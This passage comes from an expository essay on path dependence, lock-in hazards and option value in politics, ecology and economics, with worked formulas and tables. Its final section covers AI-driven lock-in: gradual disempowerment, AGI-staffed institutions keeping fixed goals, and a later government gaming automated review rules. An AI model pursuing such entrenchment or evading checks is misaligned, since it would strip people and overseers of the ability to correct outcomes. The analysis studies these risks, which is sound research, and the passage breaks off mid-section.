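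Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that the evidence for QWERTY's inferiority is weak. But even if David is wrong that QWERTY is inferior, he could still be right that early events selected it. That second claim matters more for measuring influence, because a standard that is as good as its rival may still no longer change when people's preferences do.

Some standards do change when enough people gain from the change and can coordinate it. For decades, railway companies in the American South used a wider gauge than the rest of the country. In 1886, after agreeing on a date, they moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days so that their trains could run on the national network.

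### Is politics harder to reverse than a market?

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) argued that increasing returns are common in politics and that some courses of action become "almost impossible to reverse". Politics has no close equivalent to the entrepreneurs in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, because someone who gets a bad law repealed shares the benefit with everyone else instead of keeping it, as the seller of a better keyboard keeps the profit. Politicians also have short horizons, so they avoid reforms whose drawbacks come before the next election and whose benefits come after it. Many institutions are hard to change by design, and people in power can rewrite the rules to help themselves stay in power.

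Public pensions are an example of a past choice that becomes harder to undo over time. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a country decided that each generation should save for itself instead, one generation of workers would have to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. The longer the old system has run, the more people have been promised pensions under it, and the larger the double payment.

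Freitas-Groff found plenty of persistence but no evidence that policies build their own support, which doesn't fit well with part of this account. This may be because he studied ballot measures, few of which reorganise people's lives as a pension system does. Still, his results suggest that neglect may be enough to make ordinary laws last.

*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. They aren't sufficient because one option may be so much better that it wins whatever happens first. They aren't necessary because constraints can also make history matter. Page uses Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance as an example. The New Deal created public pensions but no national health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from attracting workers with higher pay but let them offer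 benefits. Many firms offered health insurance, and workers came to expect it. Increasing returns explain some of this spread, but the wage controls, a constraint with a different purpose, helped start it.

Page also separates processes in which the order of events matters from those in which only the totals do. In Pólya's urn, the sequences red-red-black, red-black-red and black-red-red each have a probability of 1/12 and leave the urn with the same contents. He calls this "phat" dependence, scrambling the letters of "path" because the order is irrelevant. Order probably did matter for health insurance. A national scheme would have displaced few employers' plans in 1935, but by 1950 it would have threatened insurance that millions of workers already had.

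His most useful distinction for long horizons is between history that affects the next outcome and history that affects the long-run outcome. If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour to the urn, the first draw still moves the expected share by 33 points at once. Every later draw depends on the ones before it, but the share always drifts back to one half, so the first draw's effect falls to 1.5 points after ten draws and 0.02 points after a hundred.

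### Telling path dependence from slow adjustment

Jackson and Kollman (2012) make a similar distinction in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*. They call a process path-dependent if early conditions keep affecting it, and outcome-dependent if only recent history does. The ordinary distributed lag model with persistence *α* below 1 is outcome-dependent. It may take fifty years to settle, but the level it reaches depends only on current conditions.

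Their test, from earlier work, lets persistence (*α*) change over time. An early event can have a permanent effect only if *α* rises to 1 at some point. Suppose a one-unit shock hits two policies, one with a persistence of 0.95 every year and the other with a persistence of 0.8 for three years and 1 thereafter.

| Effect remaining after | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
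| Slow adjustment | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Path dependence | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For the first thirteen years, the shock with the permanent effect looks weaker than the other. A researcher who fitted a constant *α* to those years could easily conclude that history matters more for the first policy.

Jackson and Kollman estimate how *α* changes and check whether it reaches 1, which in short series is as difficult as testing for a unit root. Freitas-Groff avoids this problem by counting how many of the proposals that narrowly passed and narrowly failed are in force a hundred years later, so he doesn't have to assume a shape for the response. But his method needs hundreds of close votes, and there haven't been that many on whether to adopt a pension system.

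Path dependence alone doesn't remove later influence. If *α* is 1 but policy still responds to opinion, each new shift in opinion also has a permanent effect. Policy is locked in only if it also stops responding to new opinion.

### Earlier and later publics

A choice that lasts gives the people who made it influence over the distant future, and usually leaves less influence for the people who live there. The government in the earlier spending example, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap between policy and what people want each year, makes the trade-off exact. Policy today is then a weighted average of what every past public wanted, and the weights add up to 1. Here is how persistence divides them:

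| Yearly persistence | Publics of the last 10 years | 11 to 30 years ago | Over 30 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.935 | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 16% | 74% |

In the last row, preferences from more than thirty years ago have about seven times as much weight as those from the past decade, and many of the people who held them are dead. Yet eventual responsiveness is 1 in every row, as it was in the spending example, so that number alone doesn't show whether a government responds mostly to living people or to earlier generations.

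The trade-off isn't always this strict. When American states gave women the vote, they made a lasting choice that increased later publics' influence. New issues, such as those raised by the internet, also give later publics decisions that nobody has already made. And later publics lose little from an old choice they would have made themselves, although their influence isn't what keeps it in place.

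The power to revise old choices doesn't guarantee later publics influence either. Bednar, Page and Toole (2012), in *Revised-Path Dependence*, analysed a process in which each new outcome also changes a randomly chosen past outcome to match it. They proved that all outcomes eventually become identical. Revision in this process spreads whatever is already common until no other outcome is left to copy.

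Thomas Jefferson wanted to limit the power of earlier generations over later ones. In 1789 he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that people need to rely on laws lasting, that repeated expiry would invite struggles over what came next, and that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations. His objections are strong for constitutions and property, since people would struggle to plan for retirement, for example, if their pensions might expire every 19 years.

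Freitas-Groff's evidence makes Jefferson's idea more appealing for ordinary laws. If old laws survive mainly because nobody looks at them, a scheduled vote on renewal would bring them back to the public's attention. But a law that expires by default is easier to end than one that continues by default, because its opponents only have to block renewal. Keeping the law in force and scheduling regular votes on whether to repeal it would give later majorities a chance to undo the choice without letting a minority end it.

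## What does irreversibility do to long-run influence?

A later majority can repeal a law that sold a public forest to loggers, but repeal won't bring back the trees. Losing the forest is different from keeping an old law because nobody looks at it, since people can still change the law once they notice it. How much influence people lose to irreversible outcomes depends mainly on how quickly an outcome responds to their preferences while it can still change, and on how soon it is likely to become irreversible.

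The American state data in Caughey and Warshaw's 2018 article give a rough value for the speed of the response. The coefficients, *β* = 0.036 and *α* = 0.935, imply an eventual response of 0.55 without lock-in. The examples below add a lock-in hazard *λ*, the chance per year that an outcome still open to change becomes locked in. The hazards are invented, so the examples illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict what will happen in any state.

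### When policy freezes where it is

Suppose that each year, before policy adjusts, there is a chance *λ* that it stays at its current level for good. The adjustment in year *k* would add *βα*^(*k*−1) to the response, but it happens only if policy has avoided freezing *k* times in a row, which has a probability of (1 − *λ*)^*k*. The expected eventual response is the sum over all years:

*β*(1 − *λ*) + *βα*(1 − *λ*)² + *βα*²(1 − *λ*)³ + … = *β*(1 − *λ*)/(1 − *α*(1 − *λ*))

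| Hazard per year | Expected eventual response | Share of the response without lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.42 | 76% |
| 5% | 0.31 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 21% |

With a hazard of 2 percent a year, policy takes fifty years to freeze on average. Even so, about a quarter of the eventual response is lost, because much of it would have taken decades to arrive.

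The formula is simpler in continuous time. If policy closes the remaining gap at a rate *r*, the response at time *t* is *m*(1 − e^(−*rt*)), where *m* is the eventual responsiveness without lock-in. The response is then growing at the rate *mr*e^(−*rt*), and policy is still open with probability e^(−*λt*). Multiplying these and adding up over all times gives

expected eventual response = *m* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*)

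The fraction *r*/(*r* + *λ*) is the surviving share. It is easiest to understand by thinking of many separate laws, each of which will follow opinion at some random moment unless it freezes first. The surviving share is the chance that following comes before freezing. When the two rates are equal, each is as likely as the other to come first, and half of the response survives. A persistence of 0.935 corresponds to *r* = 0.067, so a hazard of 6.7 percent a year halves the public's eventual influence. (In the yearly version, 6.1 percent is enough, because the freeze comes before that year's adjustment.)

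Slow systems therefore lose a larger share of their long-run response than fast ones. Caughey and Warshaw's 2022 book reports a quicker but smaller response for economic policy than the article does, 0.33 compared with 0.55. At a hazard of 10 percent, 62 percent of the book's response survives and 37 percent of the article's. The remaining responses are nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.20, because policy will usually have frozen before the two curves diverge.

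These expected values average over very different histories. With a 10 percent hazard, one policy in ten freezes before its first adjustment and never responds. The median response is 0.18, and about one policy in eight stays open long enough to reach 0.41 or more. Part of the reduction in the expected response comes from uncertainty about the freeze date. If policy were certain to have exactly fourteen more yearly adjustments, the response would be 0.34. With a hazard of one in fifteen, which allows fourteen adjustments on average, the expected response is only 0.26, because a few extra decades of adjustment raise the response less than an early freeze lowers it.

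Averaging hazards across issues is risky for a similar reason. If half of all issues never freeze and the other half have a hazard of 20 percent, the mean hazard is 10 percent. Using that mean gives a response of 0.20, but the actual mean response is 0.33.

A freeze can also make the effect of a one-year shift permanent, as in the earlier example of a policy that locked in at the end of 2002. The expected lasting effect is *λ* times the expected response to a permanent shift, so at a hazard of 10 percent it is 0.02 for a one-year shift in mood. A permanent shift is a series of these one-year shifts. The first contributes 0.020 to the final outcome, the second 0.018 and the eleventh 0.007, because policy is more likely to have frozen by each later year.

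Lock-in also makes the influence of older opinions last longer. Suppose policy is one unit away from where today's opinion would eventually take it, because people once wanted something else. That gap would eventually close without lock-in, but with a lock-in hazard of 10 percent, an average of 63 percent of it remains permanently.

### When the outcome jumps somewhere else

A frozen policy still reflects what people wanted before the freeze, but some irreversible changes erase that influence too. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) describes how overfishing and nutrient pollution put Caribbean coral reefs under growing stress in the 1960s and 1970s, though the reefs seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981. Then a disease killed almost all the sea urchins that had kept algae in check. Algae took over, the corals crashed, and the reefs had still not returned to their former state when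 Dakos wrote. Suppose an island's voters had spent ten years pushing their government to protect slightly more of its reef. Once the urchins died, the reef might have looked much the same whatever those voters had wanted.

This is displacement: the outcome jumps to a state unrelated to preferences and stays there. If the jump would have come at the same time whatever people wanted, then afterwards the world in which opinion changed and the world in which it didn't have the same outcome, so the response is zero. After *h* years the outcome has escaped displacement with probability (1 − *λ*)^*h*, which makes the expected response

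(1 − *λ*)^*h* × *β*(1 − *α*^*h*)/(1 − *α*)

At a hazard of 10 percent, this rises to about 0.10 after seven or eight years and then falls towards zero. In any single society, the response instead rises along its ordinary path until the year of the jump, then drops to zero.

Confusing displacement with freezing can lead to bad advice. If an outcome is about to freeze, a campaign that moves it slightly this year may have an effect for centuries, so it makes sense to act quickly. If the outcome is about to be displaced, the same campaign helps for only a few years, and its supporters would do better to work on preventing the displacement.

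### When influence wears away

People can also lose influence without any sudden event. Imagine a legislature that gives a few of its powers each year to an agency that voters can't reach. If *β* falls by 10 percent a year while *α* stays the same, the response to a permanent shift after *h* years is

*β*(*α*^*h* − 0.9^*h*)/(*α* − 0.9)

The response peaks near 0.17 after about twelve years and then fades, because policy loses 6.5 percent of its earlier movement each year and the weakening effect of opinion no longer replaces the loss. The first-year response is 0.036, the same as it would be without erosion, and the four-year response is 0.11 instead of 0.13, a difference that few studies could detect. A researcher who took the first-year figure and assumed constant coefficients would predict an eventual response of 0.55, when the correct figure is zero.

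Here are the three kinds of loss side by side, each at 10 percent a year:

| Years after a permanent shift | No loss | Freezing | Displacement | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The columns differ a great deal for people whose opinions change now. For people whose opinions change twenty years from now, the expected response, seen from today, is in every case 12 percent (0.9²⁰) of what it would be if the shift came now. With freezing or displacement, they have a 12 percent chance of having as much influence as people have today, and otherwise they have none. With erosion, they are certain to have about an eighth as much.

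If influence is eroding, researchers should see the first-year effect decline from one era to the next, provided they estimate each era separately. If they pool a shift from the start of the period with one from ten years later, they get an average first-year effect of about 0.024, which implies a reassuring eventual response of 0.37. The trend in the American states seems to go the other way, at least for economic policy, where the estimated first-year effect has grown since the 1960s. By contrast, a constant risk of freezing or displacement doesn't change the coefficients until the year one of these happens, so even an excellent record of past responses can't rule it out.

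### If people can affect the hazard

The calculations so far assume that *λ* does not depend on public opinion. If people can change the hazard, they have a second way to influence the outcome. Suppose the same shift in opinion that moves policy also leads voters to demand a rule against permanent commitments, and the rule cuts the hazard of freezing from 10 to 5 percent. The expected eventual response rises from 0.20 to 0.31, though the first-year response hardly changes. The chance that policy will still be open after twenty years rises from 12 to 36 percent, so later publics are also more likely to be able to change it. A regression of policy on opinion would not detect most of these gains.

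People can also raise the hazard. Suppose a majority has the policy it wants but expects opinion to turn permanently against it. At a hazard of 10 percent, it can expect to keep 63 percent of the difference between its policy and the one its successors will want. Raising the hazard to 50 percent would increase that share to 94 percent. Guido Tabellini and Alberto Alesina described a related incentive in 1990. In their model, today's median voter expects a different median voter to decide next time, and is therefore too eager to take irreversible actions.

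Sometimes people vote on whether to make an irreversible change. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) analyses an electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union, where leaving is final and staying allows another vote. In any year, some people would gain from being out and the rest would lose, and the share who would gain varies with passing events such as a recession or a pandemic. Being out gives a payoff of 1 to those who gain and 0 to those who lose, while staying gives everyone ½.

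If leaving were reversible, the best policy would be to follow each year's majority. Because leaving is final, a narrow majority isn't a good enough reason to give up all later votes. In their model, the threshold that maximises total welfare is 50 percent plus the value of being able to decide again. Suppose the share who would gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and next year counts 95 percent as much as this year. The best threshold is then 82 percent. A voting rule can therefore directly set the lock-in hazard, *λ*, which is 50 percent a year under simple majority rule and 18 percent with the higher threshold. Britain used a simple majority in 2016, while Montenegro required 55 percent for independence in 2006.

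Expecting lock-in can also help to cause it. Suppose only 40 percent of people would gain from leaving in an average year. By Moldovanu and Rosar's formula, it is then best never to leave, as long as next year counts at least 83 percent as much as this year. Even people who would gain from leaving this year may agree. But if they expect everyone else to vote for short-term advantage, they expect the union to end soon whatever they do. Staying then preserves very little, so they may as well vote for this year's gain, and the union ends in the first year when a majority would gain from leaving. A large enough supermajority requirement prevents this, because voters can then expect the union to last.

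Moldovanu and Rosar acknowledge that a supermajority rule lets a minority keep the status quo against a majority that may be right to want change, but they find that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. They also consider a rule under which staying becomes permanent too if it wins by a wide enough margin, with a new vote whenever neither side reaches its threshold. Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave, suggested something similar before the British referendum when he said that a 52–48 win for staying would leave the matter unfinished, but a two-to-one win would end it. In the model, this rule removes the self-fulfilling rush to leave and makes the exact threshold less important. But a decisive win for either side also prevents later voters from deciding the question, so the rule can raise welfare while reducing their influence.

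### Larger and slower responses near a tipping point

Many changes that people call irreversible are reversible, but much harder to undo than to cause. Shallow lakes are the best-documented example, according to Dakos. Underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. As more nutrients wash in from farms, the lake can stay clear for a long time, until the plants can no longer cope and the water turns murky. Lowering nutrients to just below the level that caused the collapse doesn't restore the lake, because murky water keeps plants from settling. Nutrients have to fall much further before the plants return. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

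A model of a harvested population that Dakos uses, from the ecologist Robert May, makes it possible to put numbers on this:

d*X*/d*t* = *X*(1 − *X*/10) − *cX*²/(*X*² + 1)

Here *X* is the size of a fish stock, say, which would grow to 10 if nobody fished, and *c* is the maximum rate of harvesting. Treat *c* as something voters decide and the model's unit of time as a year. Solving for the level at which the healthy stock settles, and for how it reacts to a tiny change in *c*, gives the following:

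| Harvest rate *c* | Fish stock | Eventual fall in stock per unit rise in *c* | Years until half of the fall has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 25 | 18 |

From the first row to the last, eventual responsiveness and the time it takes to appear both grow about twentyfold. They grow because the stock recovers less strongly. The initial effect barely changes, since a unit rise in *c* at first removes fish at a rate of 0.99 a year in the top row and 0.96 in the bottom row. In the lag model's terms, yearly persistence rises from 0.46 to 0.96, which raises the long-run multiplier.

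The healthy state disappears at a harvest rate of about 2.604, so a rate of 2.61 sends the stock down to 0.44. If alarmed voters then cut the rate to 2.5, which would have supported a stock of 5.8 before the collapse, the stock rises only to 0.46. It returns to the healthy state only if they cut the rate below 1.79. No single slope describes their influence after the collapse, because a moderate change in what people want has almost no effect on the stock, while a large one brings a full recovery.

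A high long-run estimate may thus have two opposite explanations. Policy may follow preferences faithfully over the long run, or the outcome may be close to a threshold where small pushes have large effects and the next push could be the last that people can easily undo. The second explanation applies only if the outcome itself responds slowly. A persistence of 0.935 in state policy is not by itself a sign of danger, since laws persist for many ordinary reasons, including neglect.

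Ecologists have tried to use this slowness as a warning sign. In a 2009 review that forms a chapter of Dakos's thesis, Marten Scheffer and colleagues explain how a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches such a threshold. They call this critical slowing down. Because the effects of old shocks linger, each year's state resembles the last one more closely (rising autocorrelation). The lingering effects also add up, so the system usually fluctuates more widely (rising variance).

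Some evidence suggests that these signals occur outside models. Dakos and his colleagues found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, including the shift about 34 million years ago from a tropical Earth to one with an ice-covered Antarctica. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a more direct test. Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

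Using these signals on societies would be much harder. The review notes that detecting a rise in autocorrelation may take a long series, and that measurement noise reduces the autocorrelation researchers observe. A rare shock can also push a system into a different state while it is still far from its threshold, in which case there is no slowing down to detect. The signals therefore give no warning of a constant hazard like the one in the earlier examples. False alarms are also possible, for instance if outside shocks become larger. In financial markets, traders also exploit any pattern that predicts prices until it disappears.

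Data from many connected places might help. When neighbouring parts of a system affect each other, they tend to become more alike before a shift, and one year of data from fifty places contains more information than one year from a single place. But American states have also grown more alike or more different for reasons unrelated to tipping points, so growing similarity among them would be harder to interpret.

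Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the time horizon. About 12,800 years ago, a collapse in Atlantic Ocean circulation probably caused severe cold in the North Atlantic region. The collapse reversed centuries later, so it was irreversible within the lifetime of anyone alive at the time.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have mostly studied irreversible choices from the point of view of someone deciding whether to make one. The classic argument comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from Claude Henry in the same year. Fisher presents it as a choice over two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

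Suppose a town owns a marsh and could build a port on it, which would destroy the marsh for good. In the next ten years, the port would be worth $2 million more to residents than the marsh. After that, depending on what residents want by then, it is equally likely that the port will be worth $10 million more to them than the marsh or that the marsh will be worth $8 million more than the port. (All sums are in today's money.) If the town waits, it will know which before it decides again.

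- Building now is worth 2 + (½ × 10) − (½ × 8) = $3 million more than keeping the marsh throughout.
- Waiting, and building only if residents turn out to want the port, is worth (½ × 10) + (½ × 0) = $5 million.

The town should wait. A planner who used only average values would wrongly choose to build. On average the port is worth $1 million more than the marsh in the second period, so the planner would value waiting at $1 million and compare that with $3 million. The $4 million difference between the two valuations of waiting is the option value, also called quasi-option value. It is the most the town should give up in the first period to keep its choice open.

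In general, option value is the average value of the best choices made after learning, minus the value of the best choice made using only average values. It can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the information. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the town in the example cares only about the average result.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in 1994. A firm that could build a factory has something like a financial option, which is the right to buy an asset later at a set price. Building uses up the option, so a project that would make money on average may still be worth postponing. Fisher showed that the environmental and business versions are formally equivalent. Being able to postpone is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something, and learning is valuable only if it can still change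 the decision.

Whether waiting is better than building now can depend on how much people will learn. Suppose the town will have only a survey that correctly identifies what residents want three times out of four. When the survey favours the port, building is worth an average of (¾ × 10) − (¼ × 8) = $5.5 million. When it favours the marsh, building has a negative average value, so the town doesn't build. The survey favours the port half the time, so waiting is worth $2.75 million, slightly less than the $3 million from building now.

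The marsh is an all-or-nothing choice, and the argument for flexibility is solid there, but it is less straightforward when the question is how much to invest. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that a firm expecting to learn its product's price before hiring workers may want a larger factory than one expecting to learn nothing, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that flexibility doesn't always mean investing less. Using a broader definition of flexibility, they find that Epstein's firm still fits the rule that better prospects of learning favour the flexible choice. They consider the real exceptions rather special.

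In the marsh example, option value is connected to influence because the uncertainty is about what people will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) bases the value of conservation on this uncertainty, and shows that under certain conditions doing so is equivalent to discounting future benefits at a lower rate. If the town waits, residents' preferences in ten years will decide whether there is a marsh, but they can have no effect if it builds now.

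But waiting can preserve later residents' influence even when it has no option value. Suppose that in ten years the port will be worth more than the marsh, by either $2 million or $10 million. If the town waited, later residents would have complete control over the decision, but they would build the port in either case, so waiting has no option value. A town that cares only about results should build at once, but one that thinks later residents are entitled to decide for themselves has a reason to wait that the option-value calculation leaves out.

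### What waiting can cost

Even in the original example, waiting costs the town $2 million in first-period benefits. Had that early benefit been $5 million, building immediately would have been worth $6 million, while waiting would still have been worth $5 million. Bernanke (1980) states in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that firms should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

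Sometimes waiting brings no information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they developed anything. If the only way to find out whether residents like a port is to build one, waiting is worth only the planner's $1 million. The town might do better to build a small, removable jetty, if it would show how residents feel about a port.

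Delay can also have irreversible effects. A government that postpones pollution controls may find that the damage is permanent. If it acts at once and the pollution turns out to be harmless, it may be unable to recover the money because, as the OECD notes, some equipment has only one use. Acting and waiting can each close off options, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting over acting.

In the port example, suppose that the shipping company might go elsewhere during the ten years, leaving the town with its marsh whatever residents come to want. If the probability of that is *p*, waiting is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) million dollars, which is less than the $3 million from building now if *p* exceeds 40 percent. An annual risk of just over 5 percent is enough to pass that threshold over ten years. The town would then do better by building now, unless it could learn sooner what residents will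 want or pay the company to keep its offer open.

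## Is AI changing society faster than public preferences can act?

Estimating the lock-in hazard for anything that AI is changing is much harder than putting 2 or 10 percent a year into a formula. The best-known argument that the hazard is high comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who call the danger gradual disempowerment. They argue that companies, governments and audiences choose AI over people because it is cheaper or better, and that people lose influence as a side effect, even if no AI system seizes power.

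The argument has four steps:

- Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well. This is partly because people control them by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and cooperation.
- AI that replaces human labour and thought removes that need.
- Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, people with less economic power have less say in politics.
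- Eventually people can no longer win their influence back, so the loss is "effectively irreversible".

Evidence for the first three steps doesn't establish the fourth. Replacing people with AI could shrink *β*, the effect of opinion on policy, without raising *λ*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

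### Did governments serve people because they needed them?

Oil provides a rough test of whether governments that need less from their citizens are less democratic, because a government with oil revenue depends less on taxes. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, some back to 1800, and found that growing resource income didn't make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of revenue that had mostly gone to foreign companies. These studies give the premise some support, but oil is a mild test because a government with oil still needs soldiers and clerks, and AI might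 replace those too.

The evidence on voting rights, by contrast, suggests that the vote gives people influence apart from the work they do. American women worked and raised children long before they could vote, but public health spending jumped only after they gained the vote. Retired people today have plenty of political influence without doing paid work.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. The threat of revolution would be weaker against a government whose police and army were machines. But perhaps people need leverage more to gain rights than to keep them. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

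### Would losing wages mean losing influence?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might concentrate power, accepts in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people may stop earning wages, but he doubts that they would lose their economic power to AI. Humans would still own the companies and the machines by default, AI systems could invest the income for them, and governments could put a tax of more than 50 percent on anything the AI systems earned. But he expects a small number of people to own most of the capital.

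Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has no other income if those payments stop, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage.

Davidson also questions how the people at the top could lose control. If developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what they are supposed to, presidents and chief executives will have truthful advisers who can warn them, and these leaders are few enough that they should be able to coordinate. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Defenders answer that a government's AI systems may serve the institution rather than its nominal leader, who would end up approving whatever the systems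 proposed. They add that leaders may knowingly give up control in the distant future for an advantage now.

This dispute matters less for the public than for elites. If a few dozen executives and officials keep control, policy may closely follow their preferences and no one else's. The outcome Davidson thinks more likely would still severely reduce public influence, though not necessarily permanently.

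### Do the losses feed on each other?

Feedback makes a loss larger, but not necessarily total. Suppose that people lose 10 points of economic influence, and that each point lost in the economy causes a loss of *g* points in politics, and vice versa. The economic loss ends up at 10/(1 − *g*²), which is about 13 points if *g* is 0.5 and about 53 if *g* is 0.9. The loss continues until nothing is left only when *g* reaches 1. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that *g* is positive, but nobody has measured it.

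The feedback between economic and political influence might even be negative. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would not resist losing their influence. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Hollywood writers' union went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. If each point of economic loss provoked enough resistance to gain half a point of political influence, and each point of political influence gained restored half a point of economic influence, the initial economic loss of 10 points would shrink to 8.

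Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI would help governments contain a revolt. Jedlička's point about differences between countries seems stronger. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so human influence may erode at different speeds. A country that kept its public in control could show others how to do it, although being slower might also put it at a competitive disadvantage.

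Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Davidson expects people to keep shaping culture as consumers, even if AI produces most of it. He thinks people exploited by this culture will visibly do badly, and others will avoid copying them. Defenders of the argument reply that whoever produces culture shapes what consumers want. If they are right, a researcher who takes people's preferences as given will overestimate their control.

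### Why would recovery become impossible?

Davidson sees gradualness as a reason for optimism. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but a slow loss of influence would become easier to understand as it went on, and people could use powerful AI to help reverse it. Opposition would also grow as more people were harmed.

But losing influence might also leave people unable to stop the loss. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in government. Visible crises take money and experts away from long-term work, so officials delegate more of that work to AI. Their own skills then decline, which makes further delegation look sensible. Below some threshold, rebuilding those skills costs more than any institution is willing to pay. In the paper's simulation, human capacity reaches that threshold within 15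 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from records of any real institution.

Defenders of the irreversibility claim also point to the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how they spend the money. Critics reply that monarchs lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real influence by centuries, but it is poor evidence that such losses go unnoticed.

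### How might AI lock an outcome in?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) propose more specific mechanisms in *AGI and Lock-in*, which examines whether an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years. Regimes have usually ended because their leaders died, successors wanted something else, subordinates rebelled or foreigners invaded. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, could remove the internal causes. AGI doesn't age, and its owners could store exact copies of its goals and check later versions against them. They could also staff the police and the army with copies of it that never rebel. A regime without serious foreign rivals would then face few threats. The researchers conclude that such an institution is feasible, which doesn't mean that anyone will build one.

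People's beliefs might also lock in. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from text those users write. They simulated the loop and looked for it in real ChatGPT conversations, where diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or tasks, and less varied conversations don't prove that anyone's beliefs have become fixed.

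Lock-in of this kind would be invisible to the usual measure of influence, because policy could remain perfectly responsive while preferences themselves stopped changing.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a situation in which each office worker saves time by passing on an AI system's answers without checking them. If everyone does this, errors build up in the records they all rely on, but no single worker gains much by being the only one who checks. Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in, although it isn't permanent in the model. People can leave it if, for example, they lose trust in the system or their institution starts to require checks.

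*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what happens when a government automates its administration and then loses power. AI output is uncertain, so agencies turn it into fixed rules about which decisions pass review and which ones officials must examine further. The more cases they automate, the more standardised these rules have to be, because there are too few people to examine every doubtful case. The rules help expose open abuse, but a later government with bad intentions can test different versions of a decision against them until one passes.

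In Peterson's main version, the chance that such a government finds a way to weaken the checks on its power without openly breaking the rules is

1 − e^(−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*))

where *x* is how much of the administration is automated, *s* is how standardised the rules are, *μ*₀ is the vulnerability that exists without automation, and *η* is how much automation adds. To see how partial repair works, take *μ*₀ = 0.05 and *η* = 1 (invented values). With *x* and *s* both at 0.3, the chance is 13 percent. A budget crisis pushes both to 0.6, which raises it to 34 percent. When the crisis is over, a democratic government cuts both to 0.5, and the chance is still 26 percent. Peterson finds that later governments may stop partway like this because the inherited systems are hard to unwind. (Peterson also uses the letter *λ*, but for the pressure to modernise.)

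Here is what each of these claims rests on:

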